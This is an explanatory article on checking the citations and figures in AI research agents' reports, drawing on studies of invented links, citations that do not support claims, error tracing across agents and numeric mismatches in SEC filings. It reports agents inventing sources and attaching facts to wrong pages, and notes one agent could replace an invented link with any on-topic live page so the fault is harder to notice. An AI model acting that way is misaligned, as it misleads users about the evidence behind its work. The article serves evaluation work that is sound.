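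Sentences with several citations cause another problem, because Onweller and colleagues score each sentence against each cited page separately. None of the three pages in the example covers the whole Home Depot sentence, so it could fail three times even if every part of it had good support. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by testing all the cited passages together.

When the checker opens the citations, four things can be wrong with them:

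| Failure | How to detect it | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The address fails and no archive holds a copy, or no publication matches the reference | The agent has offered no evidence |
| The link is dead | The address fails, but an archive holds a copy | Unchecked until someone reads the copy |
| The source is off topic | The page opens but concerns something else | Unsupported, perhaps because the agent attached the wrong citation |
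| The source is real and relevant but does not contain the claim | Someone compares the claim with the passage | Unsupported, or contradicted if the page gives a different answer |

Paywalls and blocked requests need a separate label, such as "could not open", because they are not evidence about the source or the claim. Hirsch and colleagues reduce the problem by reading the copies saved in the agent's log during its search. They also discard any cited address that is missing from the log, which is an easy way to catch invented links. An investor who has only the finished memo must fetch the pages again, and they may have changed since the agent read them.

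### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) audited whether cited web addresses exist. One part of the audit separated invented links from dead ones. The researchers requested every address cited by ten models and agents in their answers to a benchmark of 100 research queries. They counted an address as non-resolving if it failed to connect or returned an error, except the error that websites commonly use to block automated visitors, since those pages are usually live. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, and otherwise as hallucinated.

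Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared to be invented. OpenAI's Deep Research had a high failure rate of 10.1%, but about two thirds of its failed links had once worked. Four OpenAI models with ordinary web search had no stale links, so all their failed links appeared to be invented. An agent that invents addresses should cite only pages it has visited, while one that cites dead pages needs a fresher search index.

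Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with simple web search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison is weak because it included only two deep research agents, and one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems. All ten systems have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rates may not describe current agents.

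The archive test is imperfect too. The researchers describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked pages, but the test also counts a real page as invented if it has disappeared and the archive never captured it. An agent can also read a genuine page and then garble its address, in which case the claim may still be sound.

In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a program called urlhealth that labels each link live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. The models answered 435 expert-written questions and could check and replace their own links over several rounds. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of links remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocking. When the researchers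 opened a sample of 600 unknown links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

This works only if the model acts on the warnings. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 48 invented links persisted through as many as 14 rounds. urlhealth also tests only whether a page exists, so an agent could replace an invented link with any live page on roughly the right subject, which would make the faulty citation harder to notice.

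### Working links that do not support the claim

PwC's study, published in May, suggests that most bad citations are already of this harder kind. Onweller and colleagues asked 14 models to research questions from two benchmarks and write cited reports, then ran three checks on each sentence-citation pair. A program tested whether the link worked, one LLM judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and another decided whether it supported the sentence's facts.

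More than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant for the 11 proprietary models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The three open-weight models often failed to produce a cited report, and the weakest scored 24% on factual support. Clicking a few links in a memo and seeing Home Depot's name on each page is therefore weak evidence that the memo's sentences are right.

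These percentages measure citations, and a failed citation doesn't mean that the claim is false. The judge gave a fact zero if the cited page contradicted it or left it out, or if the judge couldn't decide. Some zeros probably come from the parser's backward rule and from sentences that needed several sources. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but report no agreement rate. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries they list, because the models' reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 queries per model.

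Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search. When they raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance held up. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Chen and colleagues found that more searching went with more correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus. Both results can be true, because an agent that reads more pages is more likely to find a short answer but also has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong page.

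In October 2025, KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, published a report containing such citations, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, with case studies of companies using AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had altered titles or other wrong details but probably matched a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero benefits from finding errors because it sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, one of which it promotes in the article. It also admits that its citation checker produces more false alarms than misses. However, the Financial Times verified the findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*.

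GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the case studies. Its table lists 12 that did, 7 that partly did and 14 that did not. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported its case study, compared with 11 of the garbled ones. The accuracy of a citation therefore didn't indicate whether its source supported the case study. One case study described the Austrian electricity company Verbund using AI agents for real-time energy analytics. The closest match for its citation was a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in a Swedish start-up, with no mention of AI agents.

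The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. It also said it expected staff to follow its guidelines on responsible AI use, which include human checks of content and sources. KPMG did not confirm in that statement GPTZero's suspicion that an AI research tool had produced the case studies. Asking the organisations was a stronger test than opening the citations, because it could show that a claim was false, not just unsupported.

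### Finding the agent that introduced the error

Hirsch and colleagues compare how information passes between agents to a game of telephone. In AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, a planner drafts an outline, searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes and the plan. The plan usually has no citations, so a fact the orchestrator takes from it reaches the report without a source.

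To find the faulty agent, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the material that agent received. For each sentence, an LLM judge works through the following steps:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
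3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, the citations are insufficient.

The tracing starts with unsupported sentences in the final report. For each one, the method first tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, the method tests the agent that wrote the supporting passages, and it keeps working backward this way until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

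While summarising several pages for one AI-Q report, the searcher invented a US Space Force plan to put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator faithfully summarised the researcher's note in the report. In another run, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service, and the orchestrator condensed them into a vague sentence that looked more plausible than the original. In a third case, which could easily occur in an investment memo, a researcher took figures for pension funds' infrastructure holdings from several documents but cited only an OECD report that did not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation.

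Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Agents that summarised one page at a time made the fewest mistakes, and the best of them had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences. AI-Q's searcher, which summarises several pages at once, made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences, and its researcher in 70.8%. The orchestrator had a lower rate, 30.9%, yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced back to it. About 31% of the errors in those reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

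This is partly because many faulty notes never reach the report. The method probably also inflates the orchestrator's share, because it stops at the first faulty agent it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error is recorded. The judge also makes mistakes, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

The diagnosis still led to two simple repairs, tested separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original snippets from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Citation precision, the share of citations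 that help support their sentence, rose from 88% to 94% with the snippets and to 91% with the instruction.

An investor can trace claims this way only if the system keeps its intermediate notes. A checker could then learn whether the comparable sales figure missing from the first Home Depot memo was lost when an agent summarised the release or when the memo was written. Hirsch and colleagues tested the method only on prose, so the memo's table of metrics would need a separate check.

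## Judging whether a source supports a claim

Once a checker has a claim and its source, it has to decide whether the source establishes the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) proposed a widely used test. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if a reader who understands it in context would agree that it is true according to the source. Like groundedness, attribution doesn't depend on whether the source is right.

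Checkers usually choose among four labels. Each row of the table below describes an invented source for the same claim, that Home Depot's comparable sales rose 0.8% and kitchens were the strongest category.

| Label | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| Supported | The 0.8% rise and a ranking of categories with kitchens first |
| Partly supported | The 0.8% rise, but nothing about categories |
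| Contradicted | The 0.8% rise and a ranking with kitchens last |
| Insufficient | An account of new store openings |

Labels vary between studies. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, uses the same four but calls the last one "not supported". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) has no label for partial support. It labels each sentence supported, contradictory or inconclusive, and a single faulty part determines the label of the whole sentence, so the second row would be inconclusive.

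A verdict of "partly supported" helps an investor only if the checker also says which part of the claim lacks support. The checker should not use "insufficient" for pages it could not open.

### Why the judgement is hard

The difficult cases are the ones where the source and the claim share most of their words. Everything in these examples is invented except Home Depot's 0.8%.

| Problem | Source text | Claim in the memo |
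|---|---|---|
| The claim drops a qualifier | "If mortgage rates fall, we expect comparable sales to grow about 1%." | The company expects comparable sales to grow about 1% |
| A correlation becomes a cause | "Customers who use our app spend more per visit." | The app makes customers spend more per visit |
| No single source states the conclusion | Home Depot: "Comparable sales rose 0.8%." Lowe's: "Comparable sales rose 0.3%." | Home Depot is taking customers from Lowe's |
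| A newer source replaces the cited one | February: "We expect growth of 1%." May: "We now expect no growth." | In June, citing the February release: the company expects growth of 1% |
| The surrounding text reverses the meaning | "Some analysts believe the housing recovery has begun. Sales data show otherwise." | The housing recovery has begun |

A checker that looks for the company, the measure and the number would find all three in the first example and miss the condition. In the second example, people who use the app may spend more because they are renovating, so the source doesn't show whether the app causes the higher spending.

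The two releases in the third example support a more modest claim, that Home Depot's comparable sales grew faster in that quarter, because a reader can confirm it by comparing two numbers. The claim that customers switched stores needs another premise, which neither release contains. A checker can reasonably accept a conclusion drawn from several sources if every step is visible and none adds a new fact.

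The fourth claim would be correct if it said "in February". A checker that opens only the February release has no way to notice the problem. The fifth needs only one more sentence of the source, but many automatic methods read a source in pieces. (A figure for the wrong quarter or in the wrong unit can also look like a match, but that calls for numerical checks.)

### Entailment models

The cheapest automatic checkers are entailment models, which take two texts and estimate the probability that the second follows from the first. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used one to grade the citations of a small research agent running on a laptop. The procedure divides the source into short windows, compares the claim with each window and keeps the highest score:

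support = max over windows w of P(w entails the claim)

The claim counts as supported if the result is at least 0.5. If a release has three windows that score 0.04, 0.91 and 0.12 for the comparable sales claim, its support is 0.91 and the claim passes.

Taking the maximum works when one passage states the whole claim, but it works badly for a conclusion that depends on two distant passages, since no window contains both. It could also fail on the housing example. If one window ends after the first sentence, it may score highly, and the correction in the next window can't lower the maximum.

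The share of claims that pass also depends on the threshold. When Chaganti's agent saw the first 1,500 characters of each source it had found, 67% of its cited claims passed at a threshold of 0.3, 58% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.7. The study's main finding, that the agent's citations improved when it saw more of each source, held at every threshold. At 0.5, the share of supported claims rose from 45% with 400 characters to 58% with 1,500.

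Someone checking a single memo needs the individual labels to be right, and the evidence for that is less encouraging. Chaganti graded the same 9,226 claims again with HHEM-2.1-Open, a model built to check whether sources support text. The first model accepted 51% of the claims and the second 52%, but they agreed on only 74.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.50. At that rate, they would disagree about 12 or 13 claims in a 50-claim memo. Chaganti didn't calibrate either model against human readers, so nobody knows which one is right more often.

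### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read a whole page, connect a definition in one paragraph with a figure in another, and give a reason for its label, but it needs specific instructions. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, requires its judge to preserve every condition, date and denominator, to label a source "partial" if it supports only one component of the claim, and not to fill gaps from memory. These instructions would help the judge catch the missing condition about mortgage rates, but not the outdated guidance unless it also received the May release.

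A judge can use only the text it is given. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters before a judge checked whether the page was on topic, and an annual filing is many times longer than that. Cutting the text is riskier when the judge has to find a particular figure, because the cut may remove it.

Judges seem to do well when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only the question, the claim and the quotations cited for it. On 70 cases, its labels matched one human annotator's 91% of the time and another's 89%, though both annotators were co-authors. The judge Hirsch and colleagues used had to find the relevant passages in everything an agent had received, and it scored lower, at 76%. The two tests differ in subject and labels, but the gap would make sense if finding the right passage is harder than reading it.

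### Checkers that search for evidence

If a claim has no citation, the checker has to find a source before judging it. SAFE, a system from 2024, splits an answer into atomic facts, sends a series of Google queries about each one, and judges each fact from the snippets in the search results. This suits simple facts such as birth dates, which a snippet may contain in full. Huang and colleagues argue that it suits research reports less well, because the evidence for a claim is often spread across a document.

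Their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads documents instead of snippets:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several broad search queries to cover the relevant documents.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a language model summarises them.
4. It asks detailed questions of each document to recover facts that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is inadequate and the budget allows, it returns to the second step. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

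For the claim that high interest rates held back kitchen renovations, the broad queries might find surveys of home improvement spending. The detailed questions would then be whether a survey reports kitchen spending separately and whether it measured the effect of interest rates. A summary could easily omit both points.

Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 621 claims from 15 research reports, counting contradictory and inconclusive claims together as unsupported. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1:

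| Verifier | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, checking ten related claims together | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

DeepFact-Eval scored 27.5 percentage points above SAFE and 14.3 above GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. SAFE was a weak baseline. The published figures imply that about 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have beaten it. SAFE tended to reject a claim whenever its search failed, while GPT-Researcher accepted sources that were merely on the same topic. GPT-Researcher's accuracy slipped to 68.3% when it was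 given a larger search budget.

Suppose the memo has 50 claims, 5 of them unsupported. At these rates, SAFE would wrongly flag about 27 of the 45 supported claims. GPT-Researcher would wrongly flag almost none but would miss most of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval would wrongly flag about 5 supported claims and catch roughly 4 of the 5 unsupported ones, at a cost of $58. The investor would then have about nine claims to examine, which is manageable, but one unsupported claim would probably remain in the memo.

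DeepFact-Eval also had some influence on the answer key. Experts wrote the first labels but proved unreliable on claims with known answers, so they reviewed AI verifiers' objections over three rounds and changed a label when the objection had better evidence. DeepFact-Eval supplied the objections in two of those rounds, so the final labels may be biased towards the kind of evidence it finds.

Results on older datasets make this less worrying. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a set of general claims. After examining the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. These estimates are probably too high, because they rechecked only the disagreements and would have missed any claims that DeepFact-Eval and the dataset both got wrong.

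### The cited source or the wider literature

DeepFact-Eval searches for any good evidence about a claim, while most citation checks use only the sources the report cites. Researchers disagree about which approach a verifier should take.

Checking a claim against its cited source is easy to audit, because anyone can open the same page and challenge the verdict. If the check fails, the writer knows which citation to fix. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to audit AI search engines and research agents. It divides each answer into statements and builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One matrix records which sources a statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. If a memo has 40 citations and the cited page supports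 the statement in 30 cases, its citation accuracy is 75%.

The second DeepTRACE matrix, which shows the listed sources that support each statement, also helps with repairs. If a source other than the cited one supports the statement, the writer only has to move the citation. But in the 2025 audit, a large fraction of statements had no support from any listed source. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Onweller and colleagues later reported nearly the same range, 39% to 77%, for proprietary models. The two studies used different questions and different rules for pairing citations with sentences, so the similar results don't show that agents have failed to improve. DeepResearch Bench, another 2025 benchmark, also tests whether cited sources entail a report's claims, according to Huang and colleagues.

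Huang and colleagues object that citation checks skip uncited claims, many of which combine several documents. In Chaganti's experiment with a small agent, such a check would have skipped between 51% and 64% of the sentences in the agent's reports because they had no citation. A citation check can also pass a claim whose source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

The experiment also compared giving the agent good sources with letting it find its own. Each task came from a real research paper, and the papers it cited served as the correct sources. When the agent received those papers, they supported 58% of its cited claims. When it searched for itself, it cited only 40% of the correct papers, but the support rate was still 58%. An investor who looked only at that rate could not tell the two cases apart. Similarly, Venkit and colleagues found that research agents could cite thoroughly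 and still give one-sided answers to questions on which people disagree.

A verifier that searches the wider literature can find the May guidance that replaced February's, and it can test uncited claims. But it is then a research agent too, and its own searches can go wrong in the same ways. It may also count five news articles that all repeat the same press release as five confirmations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can only compare claims with existing literature, so it can't settle a question that the literature doesn't address or on which published findings conflict.

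Someone therefore has to check the verifier as well. This is easier if the verifier records its sources and reasons, because a person can read those without repeating the search.

Wu and colleagues avoid having to choose by recording two verdicts. Their judge first reads the pages that the report cites and decides whether they support the claim. If necessary, the system then runs a limited search for other evidence. The new evidence can change the verdict on the fact, but not the verdict on the citation. This prevents a lucky search from excusing a bad citation. Applied to the Home Depot memo, the two verdicts would point to different repairs:

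| Verdict on the citation | Verdict on the fact | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Contradicted | The source is wrong or out of date | Correct the claim and replace the source |
| Insufficient | Supported | The agent cited the wrong page | Replace the citation |
| Not cited | Supported | The agent omitted the citation | Add the source that the verifier found |
| Contradicted | Supported | The agent misread the page, or the sources conflict | Read both sources |

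In one case, a report from Google's Gemini agent described how a machine called a spinning cone column removes alcohol from wine. It gave two operating stages with their temperatures, but the study it cited was about GoLo, a different technology that runs continuously and has no moving parts. A checker that tested only the link and the topic would have passed this citation. After the verifier found the mismatch, the report's score for evidence fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. In another case, a software manual confirmed a technical explanation that the judge had doubted, and the score rose from 4 to 5.

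The verifier also made mistakes. It summarised the wine study's findings on aroma incompletely, and a wider audit found mismatched publication years and lower scores for reports whose sources the verifier couldn't open. The checks didn't bring the benchmark closer to human preferences, since it agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports with or without the verifier's feedback.

That result is weak evidence of whether the checks were correct, because readers comparing two long reports also consider coverage, reasoning and clarity, and one bad citation will rarely change which one they prefer. The system also checks only claims that could affect a score, so most sentences never reach the verifier.

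The same selectivity would make sense for an investor. Checking the cited filing is normally enough to confirm Home Depot's reported sales, since the filing is the authority on what the company reported. For a claim about why sales changed, it is worth searching beyond the filing, particularly if the investment case depends on that claim.

### What an exact quotation can prove

Having the agent quote the supporting words beside each claim seems like a simpler solution. The investor doesn't have to look for them, and a program can confirm that they appear in the source.

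Zhang and colleagues tested this on four clinical guidelines for heart disease and diabetes. They generated 222 questions from the guidelines, gave 14 models the same retrieved sections and told them to attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and omissions marked with an ellipsis. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. The last column below comes from a second test, in which the instructions asked for a quotation that supports every point of the claim instead of a short quotation.

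| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims with full support from their quotations | Full support after the change in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

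Most of the larger models could copy text accurately, but they often copied too little. Of the 645 claims for which Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation, the judge found only two that the quotation did not support at all and none that it contradicted. When a quotation fell short, it was usually missing a detail. In one answer, Opus 5 said a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the risk, but not when to start.

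Across all 14 models, about 87% of the shortfalls were additions like this one. The others mostly made a recommendation sound stronger or applied it to too many people. Only 12 of more than 3,100 turned an association into a cause. Causal errors would probably be more common in investment memos, which try to explain why sales and profits changed, than in clinical guidelines, which mainly recommend treatments.

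The 37.1% figure for Opus 5 comes from the first of three runs; the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but even among sentences of fewer than 25 words, 59% of Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, gave both models lower scores. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, it found full support for 29.6% of Opus 5's and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 37.8% and 76.9% for the main judge.

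Much of the missing evidence was in the text the models had read. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to search that text for passages covering the unsupported details, which raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1%. A program confirmed that the new passages existed, but no separate judge checked whether they filled the gaps, so this figure may be too high. The change in instructions is more practical. It made quotations about 27% longer and raised the share of quoted claims with full support by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

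A quotation that seems to support every point can still mislead. In the mortgage example, an agent could quote "we expect comparable sales to grow about 1%" and leave out the condition at the start of the sentence. The program would find an exact match, and a judge that sees only the claim and the quotation, as in the clinical study, would find full support. The words "the housing recovery has begun" would also pass both checks. Giving the judge the surrounding paragraph should let it catch both errors.

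Even an exact quotation from February's guidance would be out of date in June. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a guideline can fully support a claim but no longer be accurate. Their test was also favourable, because they wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there. An agent writing about Home Depot may find no passage that supports its claim, and requiring a quotation could lead it to attach the closest match instead.

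## Checking figures: periods, units and definitions

A program can confirm that "0.8%" appears in Home Depot's earnings release, but the release contains many other figures, and a memo could copy one exactly and attach it to the wrong quarter or measure. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call this mistake "right number, wrong account". They asked three research agents about US companies' official filings, and a financial analyst confirmed these four mistakes:

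| What is wrong | What the agent reported | What the filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Point72 investment group held 256 shares of Take-Two Interactive (GPT-6 Astra) | One firm in the group held 256 shares. The whole group held 2,854,645 |
| Line item | Exxon Mobil's current debt was $4,892 million (Claude Opus 5.5) | That is only the long-term debt due within a year. Current debt was $4,955 million |
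| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 was $7,832 million (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | That figure comes from the first-quarter report. The year-end figure was $9,227 million |
| Unit | A JPMorgan pay table listed $0.54 million (Claude Opus 5.5) | The table listed $542. The agent read dollars as thousands |

In each case the agent copied the digits correctly, so checking only the digits would miss the error. A figure can also follow a different accounting basis or definition from the one the reader expects. To catch any of these mismatches, a checker has to know what the number measures, which US filings record with unusual precision.

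### What a filing records about each number

US public companies file quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and annual reports (Form 10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. The financial statements in these reports follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules for measuring items such as revenue, profit and debt. Companies often publish non-GAAP figures too, such as profit excluding the cost of closing stores. A company can therefore have two correct profit figures for the same quarter, and a memo that compares one company's GAAP profit with another's non-GAAP profit will mislead its reader even if both figures are accurate.

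Programs can read the statements because companies label the numbers in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which the SEC made mandatory for financial statements in 2009. Under rules adopted in 2018, companies put the labels inside the report itself. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* explains that they then need to prepare only one document for both people and programs.

Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, shows what lies behind one number in Apple's annual report for fiscal 2021. A person reading the cash flow statement sees "880". A program also sees this:

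| Part of the label | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | Proceeds from issuing common stock, a tag from the shared US GAAP dictionary |
| Company | Apple's SEC identification number |
| Period | 29 September 2019 to 26 September 2020 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Rounding | To the nearest million |

A figure in a fiscal 2021 report can belong to fiscal 2020, so a checker that goes by the document's date can get the year wrong. Companies declare which lines add up to which totals in a separate file called the calculation linkbase. This gives a checker a formula that does not come from the agent.

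Filed data still contains mistakes and gaps. Martin tested 104,408 declared totals in annual reports from 200 companies. Only 87.7% added up exactly, and most of the rest failed because one of the declared parts had no number for that period. When every part had a number, 98.7% of totals added up. The SEC's filing system accepts reports whose totals don't add up. Palantir once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) describes a system that tests filed values against the accounting dictionary and audit rules, but its evaluation includes only known violations, so it can't measure how often the system would raise false alarms.

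Companies also rearrange their statements. Apple's next annual report combined the 880 with another line of −126 and reported 754 for the same year under "other". Both versions were correct when Apple filed them. Luo and colleagues therefore let evidence support or refute a claim only if the two match in company, period, metric definition, accounting basis, scope, units and source version. A full-year growth rate of 2%, for example, would not refute a quarterly rate of 0.8%, because the periods differ.

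### The Caterpillar calculation

Even when every number has the right label, an agent can combine the numbers wrongly. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say how significant the Resource Industries segment is to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The agent had also retrieved the revenue of all reportable segments, the divisions whose results Caterpillar must disclose separately, and dividing by that figure would have given 17.5%.

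When a company's segments sell to one another, their revenues add up to more than the company's. In the first quarter of 2025, Caterpillar's reportable segments sold about $14.4 billion to outside customers and $1.2 billion to other parts of the company. The company's total leaves out these internal sales, which it would otherwise count twice. If a segment's revenue includes internal sales, dividing it by the company's total overstates the segment's share.

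Re-running the division would not catch the error, because 19.1% is the correct quotient of two real figures. An investor who wanted only a rough idea of the segment's size might accept 19.1%. A checker can reject the figure only if it has a definition of the measure from a source other than the agent.

Checking a figure also requires knowing which report it came from. In 2025 Caterpillar moved responsibility for wear and maintenance components into its Resource Industries segment and moved electronics and control systems out. Its note on *Segment information* adjusts the 2023 and 2024 figures to match. The segment's share in an earlier report may therefore cover a somewhat different business from its share in the 2025 report. Case studies in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real financial requests, found that agents struggle to compare financial data on a consistent basis.

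### How FinVerify checks an answer

Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify around errors from Agent Finance Reasoning, a dataset of 357 financial analyses by AI agents, 190 of which the dataset labels wrong. They had a language model assign each wrong analysis to one of five categories according to the earliest cause of the error. FinVerify has a set of checks, or protocol, for each category:

| Category | Errors | What the protocol checks | Authority |
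|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | 145 (76.3%) | The evidence contains each number, and filed facts agree with it | Cited documents and XBRL data |
| Financial-model fidelity | 32 (16.8%) | The agent used the right definition and formula | A registry of standard definitions, or the question itself |
| Comparability | 8 (4.2%) | Periods, units, entities and accounting bases match | XBRL labels |
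| Temporal integrity | 3 (1.6%) | The sources were public by the date of the decision | SEC filing dates |
| Accounting integrity | 2 (1.1%) | The arithmetic is right and totals add up | A re-run of the calculation, and the calculation linkbase |

When investors test a strategy on past data, the test needs to use only information that was available at the time, because later information makes the strategy look better than it was.

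If the classification is roughly right, checking an agent's arithmetic would catch very few of its errors. But the classification came from a single model call for each analysis, and no person validated the labels. The categories also overlap. One agent took Walmart's income from the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. A classifier could reasonably label this error as either a bad source or a wrong definition. The 76.3% for source fidelity is therefore a rough estimate.

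To check an answer, FinVerify goes through these steps:

1. A language model lists the numbers in the agent's calculation. For each one it gives a verbatim quotation from the evidence and proposes a period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis.
2. A program confirms that the quotation exists and contains the number. If it doesn't, the program discards the quotation and the number counts as unsupported.
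3. Fixed rules decide which protocols apply. Source fidelity applies to every numerical claim, but temporal integrity applies only if the task has a cut-off date.
4. Programs run the checks and record whether each one passed, failed or could not finish.
5. FinVerify accepts the answer if every applicable protocol passes and rejects it if any of them proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains.

Some of the checks use Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true together. In one case the question was Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025, and the answer was $8,946 million. The language model found four figures in the evidence that added up to exactly this amount, and the checks on sources, dates, comparability and arithmetic all passed. The company's calculation linkbase, however, lists five parts (in millions of dollars):

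3,225 cash + 1,656 short-term investments + 1,963 receivables + 4,804 inventory + 2,102 prepaid expenses = 13,750

The solver received the five filed values xᵢ, the company's formula f and the stated answer v as conditions:

xᵢ = filed value of part i

v̂ = f(x₁, …, x₅)

|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

Here v̂ is the expected total and τ is the rounding tolerance, which was 1.375. The conditions can't all hold, so FinVerify rejected the answer. The gap equals the inventory figure, so the agent or a reviewer can see what to fix. A calculator would have found the same gap, and in its main test on this kind of question FinVerify recomputed the totals without Z3. Z3 is more useful when a calculation has many conditions, because it can identify which ones conflict.

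The checks depend heavily on the first step. A genuine quotation proves that a number appears in the source, but the language model may still assign it the wrong period or unit. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) reports such errors in the system that FinVerify's source and accounting checks build on. That system's verifier once rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it had compared the answer with facts from fiscal 2026.

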